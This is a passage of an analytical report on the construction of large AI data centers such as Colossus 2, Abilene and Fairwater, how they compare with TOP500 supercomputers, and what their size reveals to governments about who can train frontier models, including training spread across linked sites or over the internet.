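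Fast construction saved Meta little time at Prometheus, because construction turned out not to be the bottleneck. Crews began clearing land for the northern tents around June 1, 2025, and at least one had its roof by October 14, four and a half months later. Under Epoch AI's 150-day rule, it would have been running by mid-March 2026. At the end of August 2026 it still had no electricity, because the gas plant meant to supply it wasn't running, and Epoch AI estimated that it would first operate on November 30, 2026. The southern row did a little better. City permits cited in Baxtel's *Meta* show that work on its six halls started between April and August 2025, and four of them were running about a year later.

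With prefabrication, a factory assembles the cooling, electrical and plumbing equipment into modules while crews are still pouring foundations, and the modules arrive ready to connect. SemiAnalysis thinks Tesla may be doing this for SpaceX. The direct evidence for Tesla's role is thin, but SpaceX's building times are unusually short. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* relays SemiAnalysis's finding that MiniHard, an extension of Colossus 2, took about five months. According to the same account, most competitors are struggling to build in 8 to 12 months.

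Repeating a building design also saves time. Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings, built on staggered schedules. The first took 16 months from land clearing to operation, and the other seven followed within about 13 more months.

At least three of the seven Stargate sites will generate power on site from gas, as xAI did, which Epoch AI expects to save time and raise costs. Abilene combined grid power with ten gas turbines on site. A 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two buildings before a larger one was ready. Building a power plant can also delay a site, as it did at Prometheus, because the site then depends on the plant being finished on time.

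### Delays, redesigns and a dropped expansion

In March 2026, news broke that OpenAI and Oracle had abandoned a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes the reported reasons. Financing talks had failed, and a winter storm had disrupted the liquid cooling and shut several buildings for days. Power for the expansion was also about a year away. By then NVIDIA would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, and OpenAI would have been paying for new buildings that held older chips.

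The last reason seems the strongest, because it applies to any site where chips improve faster than power can be delivered. OpenAI said it chose to put the capacity elsewhere, which is consistent with that reason. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" but never addressed whether the expansion lease had been abandoned.

Oracle also insisted that the original eight buildings were on schedule. Tom's Hardware reported that they were due in mid-2026. In September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight. Epoch AI estimated a date of November 1 for the last two, based on how they looked in March.

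After the expansion was dropped, Microsoft took over the adjacent site, now planned at 900 megawatts. Construction continued, so satellite images would have shown much the same project even though it was now for a different company.

In January 2025, Microsoft paused work on two areas of its Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, while the first phase continued. It said it was evaluating "recent changes in technology", according to Global Construction Review's *Microsoft delays further phases of AI data centre construction*. The pause led to a redesign. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that by May 2026 crews had regraded the land for nine buildings in a new layout. Epoch AI now expects the full site to be finished in May 2028, rather than in September 2027 as it forecast in November 2025. Despite the delay, the finished site would have 2,263 megawatts of IT power,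 more than any other that Epoch AI tracks.

The first phase was also delayed. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* said it would operate in 2025. By September of that year, Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* (2025) gave the date as early 2026. The building opened on April 16, 2026, 33 months after land clearing began.

SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter* disputes the claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 was running late. It distinguishes between speculative projects whose dates were never realistic, advanced projects with inexperienced developers, and projects that run into permit trouble or local opposition. The distinction matters for forecasting because a project that was never likely to happen is little evidence of how long a serious builder takes. But local opposition can stop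 serious builders too. Lordstown, Ohio, where a Stargate site is under way, has banned future data centers.

None of the five gigawatt sites was a speculative project, yet the three that reached a gigawatt did so two to four months late. An outsider could reasonably estimate a completion date by adding about three months to an experienced company's schedule.

### SpaceX's target for 2027

In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that the company was aiming for 10 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2027. Other accounts say he promised to add 10 gigawatts in 2027 alone, and by November the target had risen to 13. Bavto (2026) reports a separate figure of 20 gigawatts of power plant capacity, which Musk called tentative and expected to shrink to about 15 as projects slipped. Bavto compares that with Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, where 9.9 gigawatts are operating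 today.

The starting point is the 1.4 gigawatts of June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* treats this as the power of the whole facilities and calculates that only 0.8 to 0.95 gigawatts reach the AI chips. That probably subtracts too much, because the figure in the quarterly report is the number of installed chips multiplied by their power draw, which excludes cooling. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that the company expects to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

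SpaceX added 1 gigawatt in the year to June 2026. To reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, it would have to add 8.6 in 18 months, almost six times as fast. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that would cost about $330 billion.

SemiAnalysis nevertheless considers the target achievable. It has identified more than 9 gigawatts across SpaceX's sites, of which 3.6 are under construction. In Southaven, Mississippi, SpaceX aims to put up a building called Gun Range in four months from bare ground, which SemiAnalysis believes would be a record for a large data center. At Starbase, SpaceX's rocket campus in Texas, two more data centers went from ground clearing in August to frames and roofs in September.

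SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* also forecasts that customers will pay $30 million to $50 million a year per megawatt for capacity that SpaceX can deliver in three to five months, enough to recover the investment in under a year. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 supports that price, at $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $50 million a year for each of the site's 300-odd megawatts. Customers are much less certain to pay that for another 8 gigawatts, and Heffernan notes that either side can end Google's lease of SpaceX chips on 90 days' notice after the initial period.

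The case against starts with electricity. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* reports that Colossus 2 has 89 turbines with a capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts, and that emissions rules will eventually allow only about half of that capacity. SemiAnalysis expects that even with 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, the site will be about 300 megawatts short, which batteries would have to cover. SpaceX now starts buildings before it has decided how to power them. This saves time if the turbines arrive, but otherwise it repeats what happened to Meta's tents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

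The favorable press coverage also relies largely on this one firm's analysis, and the target comes from the person who announced a gigawatt in January. A tenfold increase in buildings is more plausible than one in running chips. Aerial photographs from autumn 2026 show large structures at two new sites, Gun Range and Project SPAM, where there was bare earth a few months earlier, but Tom's Hardware found no evidence of chips inside.

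## How the new clusters compare with earlier supercomputers

LineShine, at a national computing center in Shenzhen, China, was first in the November 2026 TOP500, the best-known ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. El Capitan, which the United States government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, was second. Neither Colossus 1 nor Colossus 2 was in the top ten. The TOP500 has appeared twice a year since 1993 and was long the standard reference for who owned the most powerful computers. It is a poor guide to AI clusters, partly because of the test it uses and partly because most owners of large clusters don't take part.

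### What the TOP500 leaves out

The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called LINPACK. The test requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits of each number. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need that precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers. Developers trained them mostly with 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s, then moved to 16-bit, and have partly moved to 8-bit, which allows only 256 possible values. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need much smaller circuits to multiply, so an AI chip can do many more operations on them each second.

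How many more operations a supercomputer can perform at lower precision depends on its chips. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle's LINPACK score is about a quarter higher than Fugaku's, but in 8-bit arithmetic Eagle is almost seven times as fast. LineShine, like Fugaku, runs entirely on general-purpose processors. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it came only fourth on a second benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic. Experts told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that first place on the TOP500 does not make LineShine the fastest computer for AI.

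The missing entries distort the list even more. Participation is voluntary, and running LINPACK takes a company's machine away from profitable work. Cloud companies also prefer not to reveal the size of their systems to competitors. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions, and LineShine is the only big Chinese system to join the list in 2026. Some American academic centers stay out as well. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as one of them.

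xAI would probably have taken first place if it had entered. Eagle's score works out to about 39 trillion 64-bit operations a second for each of its roughly 14,500 H100s. At that rate, the 100,000 H100s in Colossus 1 would have scored about 3.9 exaflop/s at launch (one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations a second). LineShine scored 2.2 almost two years later. A machine as large as Colossus 1 would lose some speed to communication between chips, and its four halls would have had to work together, but it could have lost two-fifths of its speed and still come first. By the same arithmetic, about half a million H100s would match all 500 listed machines combined. NVIDIA had shipped at least 2.5 million by the end of 2024.

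The TOP500 list has also nearly stopped changing. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, the fewest in the list's history. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that most new hardware now goes to AI data centers instead. The combined speed of the 500 machines rose by 4.4 percent in six months. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 alone rose by about a third, from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000 H100e.

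### El Capitan in H100-equivalents

El Capitan is the natural public machine to compare with Colossus 1. It was the largest publicly owned system that Pilz and colleagues found, and it reached the top of the TOP500 two months after xAI announced its launch. It has about 44,500 AMD MI300A chips. AMD rates each one at 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, almost the same as the H100's 1,979 trillion. The conversion is therefore simple:

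44,500 × 1,961 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 44,100 H100e

Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22 percent of the performance Colossus 1 had after xAI doubled it to 200,000 chips. That is equivalent to 44,000 chips, nearly the same answer. El Capitan's theoretical peak is 2.8 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and about 31 times higher in 8-bit arithmetic.

Frontier, an earlier public supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led the TOP500 from June 2022 until El Capitan replaced it in November 2024 (Capacity Media, *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500*).

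| Machine | H100e | Peak IT power | Cost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 14,600 (16-bit) | 37 MW | $600 million | 3 years, contract to first place on the TOP500 |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 45 MW | $600 million | About 5 years, approval to first place on the TOP500 |
| Colossus 1 at launch | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion | 131 to 176 days, decision to launch |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | About $36 billion | 15 months, land clearing to this size |

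Colossus 1 opened with more than twice the compute of El Capitan, and Colossus 2 had 25 times as much by November 2026. The TOP500 lists 29.7 megawatts for El Capitan and 24.6 for Frontier, but these are averages during the benchmark. The table multiplies them by 1.5 to estimate peak power, using the typical ratio found by Pilz and colleagues. Frontier's H100e figure is based on 16-bit speeds. Its older chips run no faster with 8-bit numbers, so using 8-bit speeds, as is usual, would roughly halve the figure. The cost given for Colossus 2 is its power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

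The US government appears to have paid much less per unit of compute. El Capitan cost about $13,600 per H100e, while Pilz and colleagues' estimate of $7 billion for the hardware of the doubled Colossus 1 comes to $35,000. That estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, but national laboratories do get large discounts. Oak Ridge reportedly paid close to half price for the GPUs in Summit, Frontier's predecessor.

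The tenfold difference in the last column comes partly from the time needed to develop new chips, so it doesn't show that governments build ten times more slowly than xAI. When the Department of Energy approved El Capitan in 2019, the chips it would use did not exist, and AMD launched them in late 2023. The laboratories order machines years ahead and help pay for the development of new hardware, whereas xAI bought chips that were already in mass production. However, counting only until a public machine ranks first on the TOP500 understates how long it takes to become fully available. Frontier's contract dates from May 2019, and researchers did not get full access until April 2023, almost four years later.

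The department is faster when it buys existing chips. Lux, another Oak Ridge machine, entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026, a little over a year after the department announced it. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux has just over 4,000 GPUs and a peak of 20 exaflop/s in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about 10,000 H100e, or less than 1 percent of Colossus 2. Procurement explains much of why public builders are slower than private ones, but their machines are smaller because they have less money to spend.

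### Six years of growth in AI supercomputers

Because the TOP500 misses most AI clusters, Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset. They ran automated Google searches for every 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the candidates by hand. They added machines from the TOP500 and from records of large training runs. They kept the roughly 500 systems that were on a single campus and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system at the time. The growth rates are based only on the 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they opened.

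The performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Hardware costs and power needs both doubled roughly every year. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, which cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts. By March 2025 it was Colossus 1, with more than 50 times Summit's performance, 35 times its cost and 23 times its power.

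Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The rest was in mixed ownership. Epoch AI calculates that public computing power still grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over this period, compared with 2.7 for company-owned computing power.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven. It includes 43 percent of the H100s that Meta was thought to own, less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, and nothing from Apple. Governments publicize their machines more than companies do, so the true private share was probably higher than 80 percent.

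Gaps in the dataset matter more when measuring the growth of the largest system, because one missing machine can change the record. The largest system in the dataset in June 2024 was a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that Google's Papillion site was more than three times as large by August. Colossus 1 was much larger than any system known at the time, but its lead over Google's site was much smaller.

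The study's forecasts were too low. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to predict a leading system of 500,000 H100e and 600 megawatts in June 2026, and one of a million H100e and a gigawatt in June 2027. Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in June 2026, a year earlier than forecast. Using the faster growth rate of company-owned systems would have given about 700,000 for that month, which is still too low.

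### Why compute doubles faster than power

Epoch AI has tracked the largest single site since Colossus 1 opened, and in June 2026 it reported that the record for compute had grown 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. That is shorter than the nine months that Pilz and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence that growth has accelerated. The newer trend is based on ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI's researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which means a doubling time of 5 to 10 months, so nine months is still possible. Epoch AI has also since cut its estimates for Meta's Prometheus, which set two of the ten records.

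The seven-month figure has held up well so far, though. The record rose from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1,475,000 about 27 months later, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI expects growth to pause before returning to the trend. In June, when it put Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100e, it wrote that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has already expanded past that figure.

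Power has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which means growing 2.3 times a year. Record compute has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Since a site's compute is its power multiplied by its compute per watt, dividing 3.3 by 2.3 shows that the record sites got about 1.4 times as much compute from each watt every year. Pilz and colleagues found a similar improvement of 1.34 times a year, nearly all of it from better chips.

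Epoch AI estimates that each of the first chips at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 at Colossus 1 but needs only about 1.6 times as much power, including its share of the other equipment. xAI could therefore increase its compute faster than its electricity supply. Amazon's chips at New Carlisle are less efficient, providing about 790 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

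Regulators might prefer a threshold set in megawatts because outsiders can estimate a site's power more easily than its number of chips. But if efficiency keeps improving at this rate, the largest site under a fixed power limit will hold about 40 percent more compute each year, and almost twice as much after two years.

### From public to private owners

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputers included Summit and its sister machine Sierra, both owned by the Department of Energy. The department had written the specifications, paid the suppliers and provided the buildings, so it knew that the machines were coming, how large they would be, who would use them and what for. It still knows this about the machines it buys. For example, half of the computing time on Lux is reserved for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. No government owns Colossus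 2, so none gets comparable knowledge of it through ownership.

Governments lost less than this suggests, since owning Summit didn't help the US government learn about other countries' machines or which companies were training the most capable AI models. The public supercomputers of 2019 were used mainly for scientific research, and companies were already running most of the largest training runs on their own or rented hardware. Governments knew the largest computers well because they owned them, but those computers mattered less to frontier AI than today's largest do.

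Pilz and colleagues are concerned about two effects of the change. Academic researchers, who have often checked companies' claims about AI, can no longer get access to comparable machines. And governments increasingly lack basic data about the computing infrastructure in their own countries. However, a government would only have to ask a few companies to cover most of the world's AI compute. Five large American technology companies held about 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 statement quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

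Public bodies with modest needs can rent computing power instead of owning the machines. But Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, and renting at frontier scale costs more than most public budgets can cover. At the rate Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, renting as much compute as El Capitan has would cost about $200 million a month, so three months' rent would equal El Capitan's $600 million purchase price. The comparison is a little unfair to renting, because the rent also covers the building and reflects the severe shortage of chips in 2026. But buying is no easier at the scale of the largest private site, Colossus 2. A public copy of it at its latest size would cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate, nearly 80 times the price of El Capitan.

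Renting also improves access more than visibility. A tenant knows about the chips it uses but may not know what else is in the building or what other tenants are training. A government that rented a large share of a site could ask for more information, for instance by requiring the owner to disclose total capacity and other large users as a condition of the contract. This would work only with companies that wanted the government's business, and many would not need it because private customers are waiting for compute.

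Governments can also demand information without buying anything. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total size of their infrastructure. This would cost a tiny fraction of the price of a machine and could cover every large owner in the country. But it would restore the early notice that came with public purchasing only if the law required companies to report before construction begins. The Department of Energy knew about El Capitan five years in advance because the project could not begin without its approval. Without such a law, a company that buys its own chips can start without telling the government.

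## What a site's size says about who can train frontier models

A government that knows how many H100e a site holds knows the site's peak compute. To work out who could train a frontier model there, it also needs to know how much of the site each developer controls and how much of that share goes to training. Even then, it knows only each developer's capacity, because a company doesn't have to use all of it for one run. Premise 1, that knowing the clusters shows who can train, therefore becomes less reliable at each step from peak compute to an actual training run.

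### How long a run takes

The length of a run depends on the number of operations and the speed of the chips:

time in seconds = total operations ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model. The calculations here use 35 percent as an illustration, slightly above the 30 percent that Epoch AI assumes in its studies of distributed training. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that lawmakers have used as a threshold, 100,000 H100e would need

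10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 1.44 million seconds,

or about 17 days. The 1.11 million H100e that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 would need about 36 hours.

| Compute | Run of 10²⁶ | Run the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100e | 84 days | 418 days | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 H100e (Colossus 1 at launch) | 17 days | 84 days | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 276,000 H100e (Colossus 1 in 2026) | 6 days | 30 days | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
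| 1,112,000 H100e (Colossus 2 in June 2026) | 36 hours | 7.5 days | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic and would double with 16-bit.

The last column is an upper limit on the size of a training run. If Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2 is right, nobody could have trained a model with much more than 6 × 10²⁷ operations there in three months. But xAI could have made one run of that size, sixty runs of 10²⁶, or none at all, and the building would have looked the same. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Lee points out that developers use this extra capacity for more and larger experiments as well as larger final runs.

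The first row of the table shows a problem for any rule with a fixed threshold. A site with 20,000 H100e can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 weeks. It would need about 40 megawatts with H100s, or about 24 with the newer chips at Colossus 2, which is small for a data center in 2026. Watching the largest sites can identify who could match the frontier, but it will miss many of the companies that could exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

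At the other end of the scale, adding chips eventually stops helping, because the more chips share a run, the more data they have to exchange every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with existing technology, runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations can't be done efficiently within three months. A three-month run of that size would need about 3.7 million H100e at 35 percent utilization, two and a half times the latest estimate for Colossus 2. Epoch AI forecast in mid-2026 that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would be about that large at the start of 2028. Beyond that size, a site could do more work in total but might not be able to train a much bigger model.

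### Who controls the chips

Colossus 1 is the clearest case of a site its builder no longer uses, since Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its only user. Under the May 2026 agreement, Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October, and the startup Reflection AI has a smaller deal.

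These leases substantially reduce what SpaceX's own AI lab could train. In mid-2026 the two Memphis sites held about 1.4 million H100e. Without Colossus 1, the lab had about 1.1 million. The chips leased to Google, probably another 280,000 H100e, would have reduced that to about 800,000 if SpaceX had built nothing more in the meantime. An observer who credited the lab with all of SpaceX's chips would then have overestimated its compute by three-quarters.

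The same mistake makes other developers look weaker than they are. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a list of the largest owners would omit both. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI lab about 1 million. xAI, which had the fastest-built site in the world, had the least of the five, at 635,000. The error ranges are wide enough that Meta's lab might have had less than xAI, but OpenAI almost certainly had much more than xAI.

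Even when one company owns and uses a site, its AI lab may have only part of it. Around half of Meta's AI compute probably goes to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. At the end of 2025, Google owned chips equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s, though many were not yet running. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had between a third and two-thirds of the compute in operation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said only that about half of its machine learning compute served its cloud business.

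Outsiders don't know who uses some very large sites. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table lists no owner or user for a data center in Nusajaya, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100e, as much as Colossus 1. It also lists neither for a site that the developer QTS runs in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and that Epoch AI expected to reach 990,000 H100e in November 2026. For other sites, the table lists more than one user without giving their shares. Microsoft and OpenAI share the two Fairwater sites, for example, and Anthropic shares Lake Mariner with G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates.

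A government could still learn a good deal from the partial information. Adding up a developer's sites gives a better estimate of its capacity than looking at its largest building. The table's entries for Anthropic in June 2026 were New Carlisle, two sites in Mississippi and Colossus 1. Together they held about 1.35 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 did at the time. (It is less certain that Anthropic has the Mississippi sites to itself.) But the total overstates what Anthropic could use in a single training run, because Colossus 1 has NVIDIA chips and New Carlisle has Amazon's, and ordinary training methods assume that all the chips are alike.

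### What the chips are doing

On the day Anthropic announced the deal for the Colossus 1 chips, it doubled the limits on how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool. The Next Web's *Anthropic raises Claude Code and Opus API rate limits* reports the company's statement that the new capacity would directly improve service for subscribers. Serving subscribers is inference, but xAI had built Colossus 1 for training. The change of use needed no construction, so a satellite photograph would not have shown it. Switching back to training could be just as hard to see, and Anthropic made no promise in the announcement about how it would use the chips in future.

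Developers don't put all their research and training compute into one model. At OpenAI, this compute was half of the total and came to roughly 900,000 H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That compute covered every experiment and abandoned attempt as well as each model's final run, so the largest single run probably used much less. Epoch AI's figures also count all the chips available to a developer, including idle ones.

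A training run can use far fewer chips than its developer has in a single cluster. By late 2024 Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model.

The difference is larger still when measured in operations. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (another word for a weight) and each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters but used only 288 billion of them for any one token, and it read at least 30 trillion tokens:

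6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

The full cluster could have done ten times as much in 90 days. Someone who predicted Meta's next model from the size of its cluster would have expected a run like Grok 4's and overestimated it by a factor of about ten. They would still have been right about what Meta could train, which is the subject of premise 1, but a regulator would have had to ask Meta what it actually trained.

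### Training across linked campuses

This section has so far treated each site as a separate machine, which is only an approximation. If developers can train one model across several sites, the size of the largest site no longer limits the size of the largest run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance problems this creates, distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centers and communities that pool computers over the internet. These two approaches need very different networks and have reached very different scales.

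Companies have already linked sites to train a single model. According to Lockwood's notes on *Multicluster training*, Google trained the first Gemini model across several sites, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to train across several campuses. The sites need not be close together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

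The simplest way to train a model across several sites is to give each site a full copy and combine the sites' adjustments after each batch, as chips in one building do. The amount of data the sites exchange depends on the size of the model, and the connection speed they need depends on how much idle time is acceptable for the chips.

Epoch AI analyzed an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The run would take about 100 days and 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training took. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process. Epoch AI allowed the sites a twentieth of that time, or about a quarter of a second, to combine their results. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the network's 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber, which is only a tenth of the time allowed. Most of the rest goes to sending adjustments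 for 72 trillion parameters, which requires links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second.

That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major cable under the Atlantic. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The study assumes that coordinating the chips within each site is a solved problem. Its training run is also more than twice the size of the largest that Epoch AI's other study considered efficient with existing technology, so the case that a network could support the run is stronger than the case that anyone could carry it out.

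Models of today's size need much less. Microsoft says the network linking its AI data centers can carry up to 400 terabits per second. If all of that capacity were available between two sites, they could exchange adjustments for a model with 2 trillion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, in under a tenth of a second.

Companies still prefer to build one large campus where they can. Long links between sites can fail, and cables that cross state lines need permits from several authorities. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication. Companies spread out mainly because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of many places than 10 gigawatts in one. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link several sites once they need more than 10 gigawatts in total.

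### Training over the internet

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the same method. Chips in a data center exchange hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few millionths of a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts internet links at hundreds of megabits per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Home uploads are slower still, typically about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, exchanging one round of adjustments to a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 8 days, and training it would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

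Researchers get around this mainly by having the chips communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the groups combine their results. The groups can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes. These shortcuts make training somewhat less efficient, and the inefficiency grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations to reach the same result.

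*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet yet by total compute. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. Anyone with the hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

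Another approach splits the model, so that each participant holds only some of its layers and can use a much smaller machine. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B this way over 40 days, on 330 contributed machines that joined and left during the run. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a comparable one on H100s in a data center. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents the training of a 100-billion-parameter model as the largest training run over the open internet. It was large only in parameter count, because Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped the run after about two days to save money.

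| Run | Hardware | Link speed | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | About 160 B200s | 110 Mb/s up, 500 Mb/s down | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Hundreds of Mb/s | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100s (an older NVIDIA chip) | 856 Mb/s up, 1,322 Mb/s down (medians) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

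The last column estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. By this measure, training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much compute as training Grok 4. Colossus 2, at its June 2026 size, could have done the computation for Covenant-72B in ten minutes.

In December 2025 Epoch AI also found that frontier training runs used about a thousand times as much compute as runs done over the internet. It calculated that the compute used in internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. The internet runs of 2026 are well below that pace. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience 40B, an internet run from the year before.

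Chips are a bigger obstacle than bandwidth to training frontier models over the internet. At its peak, Folding@home, a protein simulation project and the largest volunteer computing effort, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's network is a more worrying comparison, because miners have put about $30 billion into hardware in the hope of profit. The same money spent on AI chips would buy roughly a gigawatt site, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that nobody is likely to assemble enough chips for it this decade.

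Training over the internet matters more for rules aimed at models well behind the frontier. A model like Covenant-72B can be trained without a conspicuous site. Avraham and colleagues designed their system so that no participant holds the complete model, which would make it hard for a regulator even to identify the developer.

Post-training is also easier to spread out than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, which can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. To train INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect collected attempts over the internet from more than 800 machines, which together used four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the weights. If developers shift more of their compute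 to post-training, a smaller share of their total compute will need to be in one place.

### Why linked campuses are still large and few

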